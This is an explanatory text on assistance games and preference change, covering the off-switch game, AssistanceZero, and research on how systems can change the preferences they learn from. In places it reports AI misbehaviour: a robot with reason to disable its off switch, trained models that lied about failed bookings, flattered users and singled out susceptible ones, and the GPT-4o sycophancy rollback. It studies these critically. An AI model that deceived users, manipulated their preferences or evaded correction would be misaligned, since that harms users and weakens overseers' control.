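Real answers are noisy, which makes questions less valuable. If people answer "Salad or pizza?" with the usual $\beta$ of 1, the answer is worth 0.25 at even odds instead of 0.5. At 77%, a single answer is worth nothing, because even if the person says pizza, the belief falls only to 35% and salad is still the better order. But a second answer of pizza would lower the belief to 8% and change the order, so the option of asking two questions is worth about 0.10. An assistant that looks only one question ahead would miss this value.

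Nguyen-Hien and colleagues accept that limitation to make the calculation practical for language. Their system treats a conversation as an assistance game and represents its belief as a few written guesses about what the user wants, each weighted by a language model. It estimates the value of a question by simulating how the user would answer. On a benchmark of household cooking tasks with simulated users, the system satisfied 56–59% of their preferences when it had examples of other users to learn from. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. Without the examples, the system satisfied about 50%.

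The user can also correct the assistant after it acts. Suppose the person can swap the salad for pizza before it leaves the kitchen. Asking costs $c$ every time, but only people who want pizza need to swap. At even odds, ordering salad straight away is therefore better than asking if a swap costs less than $2c$. In tests with Llama 3.1 8B, allowing corrections reduced the total number of questions and corrections for this system but increased it for all the other methods.

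More reasoning doesn't replace this calculation. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini with ordinary prompting, effort settings above "low" produced very few questions and didn't consistently improve the answers. The model seemed to use the extra effort to write a better answer to its first interpretation.

### Correction and the off switch

A person who stops an assistant also gives it information. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, use this to study whether a system has a reason to let people turn it off. A robot can take an action, but it does not know the action's value $U$ to the person. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) adds a chance move at the start that sets $U$, so that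 both players know the rules but only the person sees the result.

If $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person allows an action of value $U$, the robot's incentive to wait is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\}$$

A person who never makes mistakes allows the action exactly when it helps. Waiting then keeps all the good outcomes and replaces the bad ones with 0, so $\Delta$ can't be negative. $\Delta$ is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to both good and bad outcomes. Nobody has to program the robot to respect the switch, because the robot defers for the same reason the lunch assistant asks a question.

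Suppose the assistant could cancel a meeting to give the person time for a proper lunch. Cancelling is worth 1 if the meeting is unimportant and −5 if it is important.

| Belief that the meeting is unimportant | Cancel at once | Wait for a person who is always right | Wait for a person who is wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| 99.9% | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

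Waiting for permission is always at least as good as acting without it when the judge is perfect, but its advantage shrinks from 0.5 to 0.005 as the assistant grows more confident. If the judge can make mistakes, the assistant does better by cancelling without permission once it is more than about 98% sure.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general version of this tradeoff for a robot with a bell-shaped belief about $U$, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$:

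$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(\text{override})$$

The slope $\pi'(U)$ measures how strongly the person's decision responds to the action's value. An override is any decision that goes against the robot's best guess. The robot has more incentive to wait for the person's decision when it is uncertain and the person is responsive. If the switch goes off at random, the slope is zero and waiting has no benefit. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch.

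One objection is that the incentive to accept correction disappears just as the system becomes confident enough to act on its own. This does little harm if the system is right, but it is dangerous if the system is wrong, because its confidence doesn't reveal the error. In the week when the salad bar was closed, an assistant with the wrong choice set lowered its probability for "healthy" to about 1 in 8,700, so it would have almost no reason to check before ordering pizza. Uncertainty about the goal therefore gives a system good reason to accept correction only if its model of people allows for the true explanation of their behaviour.

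In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior. Making it less certain than the evidence warranted strengthened its reason to wait but made it worse at choosing what to propose, especially when it had many actions to choose from. They also point out that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information in this game. If it could learn $U$ in some other way, it might have a reason to disable the switch, learn $U$ that way, and then decide for itself.

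### AssistanceZero

Exact solutions work for a choice between two lunches but not for large problems. Earlier research on assistance games mostly used small grids with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistance game in the video game Minecraft with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. A person has to build a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see, in a space of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, and both of them can place or break blocks. Each correct change earns both players a point, and each incorrect one loses them a point. Houses have a lot of structure, so the assistant can often infer part of the plan. For example, it can dig out a foundation after watching the person mark the outline.

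Laidlaw and colleagues first trained the assistant with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a policy according to the rewards it receives. The rewards were very noisy because they depended on the person's actions as well as the assistant's, and because a sensible guess about the blueprint could still be wrong. Early in training, most of the assistant's changes lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own changes helped a little, but the researchers warn that this could be dangerous, because an assistant might then stop the person from working so that it can do the work itself.

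PPO has to learn what the person wants and what to do about it from the same noisy signal. AssistanceZero separates the two. It extends AlphaZero, which mastered Go and chess by searching through possible future moves. Such a search needs to know what will happen after each move and how much reward it will bring, but in an assistance game both depend on the hidden goal. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network with four outputs:

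- the probability of each type of block at each position in the finished house
- the person's next action
- the expected future reward
- a promising action for the assistant

The search uses the first two outputs to simulate what might happen, and the last two to choose which possibilities to explore. During training, the simulator has access to the blueprint, so the network can learn to predict it directly instead of inferring it from rewards.

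Laidlaw and colleagues tested each assistant on 1,000 new houses with a simulated person:

| Assistant | Share of house that the assistant built | Person's building actions | House completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 200 | 70.8% |
| PPO | 0.0% | 203 | 71.6% |
| PPO, best version | 7.2% | 191 | 74.1% |
| AssistanceZero | 27.0% | 158 | 79.8% |

After training, AssistanceZero did just as well when it skipped the search and used the network's suggested actions. Its advantage therefore came from better training, not from extra computation during the test.

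In a study with real people, each participant built the same house several times with different assistants and rated how helpful each one was out of 5. AssistanceZero scored 3.1, an assistant trained by imitation scored 1.7, and a human expert scored 4.0. Participants also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

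This is good evidence that solving an assistance game can produce a useful assistant, but weaker evidence that the approach beats current ways of training chatbots. The imitation assistant learned from 10,000 simulated building sessions but only nine recorded sessions of a human expert helping someone. The comparison didn't include full RLHF, because people find it hard to judge an action such as a step to the left in isolation.

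### Which model of a person to train with

An assistant trained with a simulated person can fail with real people who behave differently. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of a Minecraft player. Two learned to maximise reward, three imitated recordings of five people, and three combined imitation with search. The table shows both reward-maximising models, the best imitation model and the best combined model. Prediction error is cross entropy on the actions of people building alone, and lower is better.

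| Model of the person | Prediction error | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising, PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward-maximising, AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with search | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The reward-maximising models predicted people worst, since they built much faster than any participant and in different ways. Imitation predicted single actions best, but its small errors added up over a session, so it built too slowly. Adding search to imitation made the predictions slightly worse but brought the building speed close to that of real people. The combined model also generally produced the assistants that worked best across the simulated players, so the human study used this model for its assistant. A designer who compared the models only by how well they predict the next action would have chosen plain imitation.

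### Goals that nobody listed in advance

In Minecraft, the designer knows that the goal is some arrangement of blocks. A conversation has no such list. Someone might ask for cake ingredients, then decide on a vanilla cake for 12 people, and later mention that it can't contain dairy. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, define an *open-universe assistance game* for such cases. It replaces the fixed $\theta$ with a set of goals in plain language that can grow, shrink and change, and the reward is the number of current goals that the system satisfies. (A system could therefore also gain reward by influencing which goals people adopt.)

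Exact inference is impossible here, so the GOOD method uses a language model for each step. The model proposes sets of goals after each round of dialogue, removes those that no longer fit, and ranks the rest. In one version, it compares two sets at a time and picks the more likely one. A set with $\alpha$ points for wins and $\beta$ points for losses gets a score of $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, where $\beta$ isn't the rationality parameter. This score isn't the probability that the goals are right, because a set judged only slightly more likely than each of the others scores close to 1, even if the person might well want one of the others.

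Comparing pairs of candidate goals doesn't help much if the right goal is missing from the candidates. In a small test with 30 multiple-choice questions, comparing pairs found the right answer every time when it was guaranteed to be among the candidates, while asking the model directly found it 56–63% of the time. When the model had to come up with the candidates itself, comparing pairs was right only 33% of the time, about the same as the other methods.

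Ma and colleagues also tested GOOD on grocery shopping, household robot tasks and coding, mostly with simulated users and language models as judges. In each domain, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat assistants that used only the conversation or a summary of it, at a somewhat higher cost. GOOD scored much higher for interpretability, but the scoring penalised any system that didn't display its goals. The more convincing benefit is that a user can read its list of goals and object to a wrong guess.

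### People who teach

People who know that a system is learning from them often choose actions that make their meaning clear. Researchers call this *pedagogic* behaviour. The system described so far interprets people's actions as attempts to get things done, whereas a *pragmatic* system also takes pedagogic behaviour into account.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an example to show why a person can benefit from teaching a robot what they value. The person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so someone working alone would make two staples. The robot would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on their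 own items but gains 4.1 on the robot's. So when a robot assumes that people always take the best immediate action, they can have a reason not to.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, July 2026) shows that a literal reading can even leave people with no way to correct a robot. In the paper's example, a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a stack of two. The person wants either a wide shape, which needs two more blocks at the side, or a tall one, which needs one at the side and one on top.

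Suppose the robot starts with a 20% belief in the wide shape, and the person places a block at the side. Someone who wants the wide shape would always do this. Someone who wants the tall one, and ignores the robot, would do it half the time because either order works. If $b$ is the initial belief in the wide shape, the new belief is

$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

This is 33%, so the robot puts the last block on top and finishes the tall shape. If the person starts with a block on top instead, the robot also finishes the tall shape. Whenever $b$ is below a third, the person can't get the wide shape, however rational the robot assumes they are.

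A pragmatic robot considers how a person would act if they expected the robot to read their moves literally. Someone who wants the tall shape would place the first block on top, because that makes their goal certain to a literal robot, while a block at the side leaves some doubt. The pragmatic robot therefore concludes that a block at the side means the wide shape. It can identify either goal after one move, whatever it believed before.

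Lazarski and Fisac prove that a single round of this reasoning gives the best possible joint strategy under two conditions. Each goal must have a signal that no other goal shares, and the person must be able to send it without any loss. Both conditions hold for the blocks, because someone who wants the tall shape can start on top and lose nothing. The second fails in the office supplies example, where teaching means a loss of 0.02.

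The method also relies on people actually teaching. Suppose the wide shape really is the goal 20% of the time. The robots would then finish the right shape this often:

| | Person ignores the robot | Person teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 80% | 80% |
| Pragmatic robot | 60% | 100% |

The pragmatic robot does worse with people who ignore it, because half of those who want the tall shape start at the side. Lazarski and Fisac reply that it still gives people more control, since they can get either shape by choosing the right first move. This helps a first-time user less than someone who uses the robot every day and can learn the convention. Their results come from calculations with idealised people, so they don't show how quickly real people would learn it.

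### Applying this to language models

In an early attempt, *Assistance with Large Language Models* fine-tuned GPT-3 to answer clear questions directly and to ask for clarification when a question was vague. This improved the model's accuracy, but it learned by imitating examples, not by working out when a clarifying question was worth asking.

Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how developers could train a chatbot on the game itself. Messages would be the actions, and $\theta$ would be a written description of a task that the chatbot can't see. One language model would play the user, and another would judge at the end whether the chatbot had completed the task. Since the reward would depend on the whole conversation, the chatbot would have a reason to ask questions early. RLHF usually compares single replies, which discourages asking questions.

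The simulated user is probably the hardest part. Eighteen recorded sessions were enough for a passable imitation of a Minecraft player, but people can respond to a chatbot in far more ways. If the simulated user can always explain exactly what they want, the chatbot will learn to ask questions that real people can't answer, as happened with the sweater shoppers.

The reward is also harder to define. A computer can compare a house with its blueprint block by block, but it has no such reference for an essay. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that the chatbot would have less incentive to deceive the user, because the judge would know the real task. That seems right, but the chatbot could still learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, just as a policy can exploit flaws in a reward model. Code is a more promising place to start, since developers can check it with hidden tests.

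Finding good actions would also take a lot of computation. The Minecraft assistant chooses from about 20,000 possible actions, most of them invalid at any moment, and there are vastly more possible short replies. But language models start with far more knowledge of what people want than the Minecraft assistant had, so standard reinforcement learning may not fail as badly with them as PPO did with the assistant.

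Developers can avoid this training by having an existing model calculate the value of each question during the conversation, as Nguyen-Hien and colleagues do. The quality of the decisions then depends on how accurately the model predicts what the user wants and how they would answer. The researchers describe trials with real users as an important next step.

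## When the system changes the preferences it learns from

Assistance games normally assume that the person's reward parameters, $\theta$, stay the same. If $\theta$ can change, an assistant trained on approval can get more of it either by ordering lunches the person likes better or by changing which lunches the person likes.

Suppose the person is a quick type, so pizza is worth 1 to them and salad nothing. After five salads in a row, they would permanently become a healthy type, for whom salad is worth 2. Over 20 lunches, an assistant that always orders pizza earns 20 points of approval. An assistant that always orders salad earns nothing for the first five lunches and 2 for each of the other 15, a total of 30. Training for total approval therefore favours salad whenever the assistant plans more than ten lunches ahead, even if the designer never thought about changing anyone's tastes.

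People's preferences also change for outside reasons, such as a new job, but in this case training rewards the system for causing the change.

### Rewards that can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe such situations with a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process* (DR-MDP). It consists of:

- a set of states $S$, such as what the person has eaten so far
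- a set $\Theta$ of possible reward parameters, such as the person's type
- a set of actions $A$ for the system
- a transition rule $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$, which gives the probability of each next state and each next value of $\theta$
- a reward function $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ for every $\theta$ in $\Theta$

The main novelty is the transition rule, which lets the system's action affect $\theta$. Carroll and colleagues use $\theta$ for the person's whole cognitive state, including beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, because existing methods for learning rewards pick up all of these.

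In a DR-MDP, unlike a problem with a single reward function, "the best policy" may not have a clear meaning. Pizza every day is best under the quick type's reward function, while salad every day is best under the healthy type's. Carroll and colleagues call a problem *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best according to every $\theta$ that the person could reach.

Even if the person's type is part of the state and one reward function depends on it, the designer still has to decide which type judges each lunch. People have views about what should happen to them at times when they would think differently, and someone might be horrified today by a future in which they were happily manipulated. The most obvious choice is to judge each lunch by the type the person has at the time, but that choice gave the system an incentive to change the person's tastes.

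To say that a system influenced someone, we also need something to compare it with. Carroll and colleagues use a policy $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ that always does nothing. A policy $\pi$ influences the person if

$$P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) \neq P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

Here $H$ is the *horizon*, the number of steps over which the system adds up reward. An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every policy that is best under that objective influences the person. The influence can be a side effect rather than the reason the policy scores well. It can also be welcome, so a good maths tutor could easily have an influence incentive.

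### Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist

In the paper's main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob or do nothing. Bob initially hates conspiracy theories and scores the first one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each later one at 100. A step in which the system does nothing is worth 10 to the original Bob.

| Horizon | Total if the system does nothing | Total if it always shows conspiracy theories |
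|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
| 10 steps | 100 | 800 |

Influencing the person's preferences yields more total reward once the horizon exceeds two steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a person who has two possible reward functions and can't change back. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it, scoring each step by the person's current preferences creates an incentive to influence the person for any sufficiently long horizon.

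Under this objective, whether the system should influence Bob depends on how extreme his scores are. If he thought becoming a conspiracy theorist was worse than −100, he could score it at −1,000, and influencing him wouldn't increase the total until the horizon reached 13 steps. But the converted Bob could exaggerate too, and each could keep answering the other with more extreme scores. Adding up their scores also assumes that both use the same scale, which comparisons alone don't establish, just as they don't for different users. In the lunch example, halving the healthy type's rewards would cut the total for salad from 30 to 15 and remove the incentive to influence the user.

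The same numbers can also describe a case where influence seems much more acceptable. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes the nudges at first, but once she has some energy she wants more of them. Many people would protect Bob from the conspiracy theories but let the trainer nudge Diana. No rule based only on the rewards and transitions can do both, because these are identical in the two cases. A designer therefore needs information from outside the model, such as whether the influence relies on deception.

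### Why the person's first preferences aren't a safe choice

An obvious remedy is to judge everything the system does by the preferences the person had at the start. The system then gains nothing by making the person easier to please, and it never shows Bob a conspiracy theory.

But suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences. The best policy by those preferences is to keep showing him conspiracy theories and, if he recovers by chance, to convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. They also give the example of a therapy chatbot that learns from a client who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, then encourages those patterns even if the client would have come to question them. Relearning the preferences every few months may not help, because someone who is locked in will express the same ones again.

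This objective can also lead a system to push people away from their first preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike being one. A system that serves his initial ambition persuades him to become a poet and keeps him one, although he now scores every step at −10.

### Short and long horizons

Another remedy is to shorten the planning horizon. In the lunch example, an assistant that plans ten lunches ahead or fewer has no incentive to change the person's tastes. A shorter horizon can leave a system too few steps to influence preferences, or end before the benefits make influencing them worthwhile.

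Some influence increases reward immediately, though. Clickbait gets a click now but makes users trust the recommendations less later, so a system with a horizon of one step will choose it. A longer horizon takes the lost trust into account, and Carroll and colleagues report that this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But the horizon at which a system starts or stops benefiting from influence depends on the kind of influence. A horizon long enough to discourage clickbait might also be long enough for the system to gain from forming habits in users.

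### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to score a system when preferences can change. The third column below applies each one to the 20 lunches, assuming the person would order pizza every day without the assistant.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts at each step | Lunch | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at that step | Salad | It can pay to make people easier to satisfy |
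| Final reward | The person as they are at the end | Salad | Earlier objections count for nothing, so converting Bob pays even with a horizon of one |
| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | Pizza | It can lock people in, or push them into lives they dislike |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been at that step without the system | Pizza | It can't help people improve on their natural development, and still makes the unhappy man a poet |
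| Constrained real-time reward | The person as they are at that step, but the system mustn't alter how their preferences develop | Pizza | It forbids good influence too, and often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person as they are now, one step at a time | Pizza | It allows clickbait and prevents planning |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen by the designer | Depends on the version | The designer has to know which version is right |
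| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Pizza | Often only inaction qualifies |

Current methods resemble several of these. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks resemble real-time reward. Standard RLHF is close to myopic reward if each reply counts as one step. If each word counts as a step, it is closer to final reward, because labelers judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or persuaded them. These comparisons depend on strong simplifying assumptions, including that the data reveals the person's cognitive state. Without those assumptions, the learned reward mixes the views of many people at many moments, and Carroll and colleagues see little reason to expect the mixture to balance those views correctly.

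ParetoUD, which they propose themselves, is the most cautious of the eight. If $\mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ as judged by $\theta$, the policy must satisfy

$$\mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi) \geq \mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta$$

From the policies that pass, the designer picks one where no other passing policy would be better for one version of the person without being worse for another. Always ordering salad fails because it leaves the quick type worse off. Ordering a salad that arrived in ten minutes and was worth 1.5 to both types would pass.

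*Constructive Alignment*, a 2026 paper by Kanwal and Tran, objects that doing nothing always qualifies under ParetoUD. This is not quite right, because the second step rules out inaction whenever another policy helps one version of the person and harms none, though such policies may be rare. ParetoUD recommends doing nothing in both Bob's and Diana's cases, so it also gives up the benefits of the personal trainer.

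### Which self has authority?

Philosophers have debated a similar question about people who make decisions for themselves. Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) discusses a theory close to the initial reward objective, on which people should act on their present aims without giving special weight to aims they will have later. On a rival theory, people should do what is best for them in the long run, but that requires a standard of "best" that isn't simply the one they hold at a particular time.

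L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that there is no rational basis for choices that change who the chooser is. Richard Pettigrew disagrees and proposes in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that people should take a weighted average of what their different selves value. In the lunch example, if the quick self gets weight $w$ and the healthy self $1-w$, pizza scores $w$ per lunch and salad $2(1-w)$, so salad scores higher if $w$ is below two thirds. But facts about the person's current type don't determine how much a future self should count. Carroll and colleagues add that if people reassess the weights at each decision, even reasonable weights could lead to inconsistent plans.

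Another question is when it is acceptable to change someone else's preferences. Paul and Sunstein suggest that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves the person better off by their own later judgment. The converted Bob would approve of his conversion, so this test is too weak for a system that can change the preferences he judges by. Pettigrew's stricter test requires the person to approve both before and after the change, and ParetoUD extends this test to whole policies. The stricter test seems like the better default for an assistant, because the assistant can't pass it just by changing someone's mind. However, it also rules out some help that people would later be grateful for.

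Sometimes people say in advance which of their preferences should take priority. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, then later tells it to ignore that request and order fast food. Her first request is a preference about her own future preferences. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the DR-MDP can't express such a preference directly, because its reward functions score actions and outcomes but not a change from one reward function to another. An assistant could ask Alice at the outset what it should do if she changes her mind, which would at least settle the cases she can foresee.

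### Is "no system" a fair comparison?

Three of the eight objectives (natural shifts, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD) rely on a comparison with a system that does nothing, and so does the definition of an influence incentive.

This baseline lets a designer limit influence without first deciding which influence is legitimate. It also gives people a reasonable minimum guarantee, since leaving someone worse off than they would be without the system requires a good justification.

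One difficulty is that "no system" can mean several things. Social media researchers have compared recommendation algorithms with posts in chronological order, random posts, other algorithms and no platform. A feed could change people's views a lot relative to one of these and hardly at all relative to another.

Without the system, someone's preferences might still develop under the influence of addiction, discrimination or advertising, so a baseline of no intervention isn't neutral either. *Constructive Alignment* accepts that this baseline is inadequate in cases like addiction and discrimination, and suggests that an educational system might be better compared with a human tutor. But whoever chooses the tutor also decides what counts as good influence.

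The baseline also becomes harder to observe as more people use AI. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) moves the problem from one user to a population, where norms change and people influence each other. If assistants shape the tastes of all of someone's friends, taking away that person's own assistant doesn't show what they would have wanted in a world without assistants. Carroll and colleagues sensibly advise more caution about influence when the baseline is hard to define, but they don't specify how much more.

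### Models that learned to target susceptible users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a language model trains on its users' approval. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models simulated the users and gave its replies a thumbs up or down in four settings: therapy-style conversations, bookings, advice on risky choices, and politics. After each round, they trained the model towards the replies that users liked and away from those they disliked.

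Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage harmful plans, claim that failed bookings had succeeded, and agree with extreme political opinions. The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background information and behaved properly with almost everyone else.

This makes the problem hard to detect. The trained models often scored much the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity. When 2% of users were susceptible, the scores did not differ. Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked better in some settings, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped lying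 about failed bookings and started talking people out of making them.

The simulated users were designed to give exploitable feedback, so the study doesn't show how often real people do. The 2% result makes this less important, since training can produce these behaviours with only a small minority of such users. A more serious limitation here is that most of the behaviours exploited weaknesses the users already had, or events they couldn't see. Only the setting with risky choices, which Williams and colleagues call unrealistic, came close to the full loop. There the model persuaded undecided users to do something harmful that they enjoyed in the short term, and they rated the rest of the conversation more highly.

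They also tried horizons of up to ten steps and found no clear increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two. Training was unstable at those lengths, so this is weak evidence against the prediction that longer horizons make more influence worthwhile.

### The GPT-4o update

A version of this problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company completed the release on Friday 25 April, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began a full rollback on Monday.

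The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made the sycophancy worse.

The checks before release failed. Automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead because of the positive signals from users. Those signals measured much the same thing as the new reward, so they couldn't provide an independent check on it.

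This is good evidence that training on approval can make a deployed model worse for its users, but it isn't evidence that the model changed their preferences. OpenAI didn't report measuring such a change, and the update lasted only a few days.

OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help if people tire of flattery, as they do of clickbait. But it also means judging the system over a longer period, and a person whose tastes have changed to suit a system can be satisfied with it for a long time. Long-term satisfaction is therefore a better target only if the developer also checks how people came to be satisfied.

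### A month of conversations

Researchers have to follow people over time and measure more than satisfaction to find out whether a system changes them. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) did this in two randomised trials with 3,534 people in total, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They distinguish *liking* something, the pleasure it gives, from *wanting* it, the drive to seek or continue it. The two usually go together, but people can want something more while liking it less, as can happen in addiction.

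The researchers adjusted a language model's internal activity to make five versions that were more or less "relationship-seeking". The warmest expressed emotions and acted as if it was invested in the user, while the coldest was formal and distant. In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to a randomly assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones, in points on a 100-point scale.

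| What people reported | Average difference | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| The model was engaging | +7.4 | The difference shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| The model was helpful | +0.2, not significant | No clear change |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose for everyone, and faster with warmer versions |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 | Fell for everyone, and faster with warmer versions |

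So the warm versions became less appealing while people became more attached to them. They also increased people's intentions to seek AI companionship in future. The month of conversations had no discernible benefit for people's psychological and social health. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences, the kind developers usually train on, overestimate how much people will approve of warm behaviour later.

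The evidence that appeal fades is strong, but the evidence that wanting grows is weaker. Sadness at the end of a conversation is an indirect measure of wanting, and it rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access to the model. The extra rise with warmer versions was also small (p = 0.045).

The model in this trial didn't learn from its users, so the trial shows that a system can change people, but not that training would lead it to do so. Williams and colleagues' experiment did involve training, but its users were simulated. Testing the whole loop directly would mean training a system on real people's approval and tracking how their preferences change, which would be hard to do ethically. In the meantime, a developer can measure use, enjoyment and benefit separately. If people use an assistant more often but enjoy it less and are no better off, a count of daily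 users would hide the problem.

### Governing preference change

Kanwal and Tran hold that AI systems will inevitably influence what people want, so the aim should be to govern this influence instead of eliminating it. Their model extends the DR-MDP by tracking the person's beliefs separately from their preferences, and by separating the system's action from the *interaction structure*, meaning how the system presents information, frames options and asks for input. Ordering salad is an action, while listing salad first on every menu is part of the interaction structure. Designers and institutions control that structure, so changing the training objective alone may not remove its influence.

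The system then tries to improve the person's estimated wellbeing, subject to five constraints:

- *Inner coherence*: it shouldn't cause too much conflict between someone's short-term wants, goals, identity and values.
- *Reflective endorsement*: the person should still support what happened when they look back on it.
- *Bounded influence*: it should change preferences only by a limited amount and at a limited speed.
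- *Epistemic integrity*: it shouldn't make people's factual beliefs less accurate when those beliefs shape their preferences.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty*: the less sure it is about what someone wants, the more it should keep their options open.

These constraints have to work together. Reflective endorsement alone would allow Bob's conversion, since it relies on his final preferences. Epistemic integrity would probably rule it out, because conspiracy theories would make his beliefs less accurate. Neither would stop an assistant from giving someone a taste for salad, so that case depends on bounded influence.

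Bounded influence compares the person's expected preferences under the system's policy $\pi$ with those under a baseline policy $\pi_0$:

$$\Delta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big), \qquad \sum_t \Delta(t) \leq B, \qquad \Delta(t) \leq \delta_{\max}$$

$d$ measures the distance between two sets of preferences, $B$ is a total budget for influence, and $\delta_{\max}$ is a limit at each step. Suppose someone would give health a weight of 20% without the assistant, and the assistant raises this by five percentage points a week. The gap is 5 points after one week, then 10, then 15. These add up to 30, so a budget of 30 runs out in the third week.

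The formula needs work. It counts a lasting change again every week, so a single shift of 5 points would also use up the budget in six weeks. $\delta_{\max}$ limits the size of the gap at any moment, although the paper describes it as a limit on speed. And because the formula compares averages, a system equally likely to push someone towards either of two opposite extremes could appear to have no influence. Carroll and colleagues' definition would detect this influence because it compares whole distributions.

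Kanwal and Tran want the mechanisms of preference change to be visible and open to scrutiny. They don't design an interface for this, but an assistant could show someone that they used to rank speed first and now rank health first, list what it recommended in between, and let them set a tighter limit or undo the change in its settings. They also propose that the requirements grow with a system's influence, so a tool someone uses once wouldn't need all this.

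None of this has been tested experimentally. The paper leaves open how to represent the layers of preference, how to measure conflict and distance, how strict the limits should be, and which baseline to use. Even after those choices, a system would have to estimate $\theta_t$ well enough to notice a change. People in the memory study gave the same answer only 68% of the time after three days, so a shift of a few points in one person could easily be noise, or the effect of something other than the assistant, such as a new job. Developers could estimate the average effect across many users by giving the assistant to a random half of them first. But that wouldn't show how much of the budget the assistant had used on any one person, because nobody can observe what that person would have wanted without the assistant.
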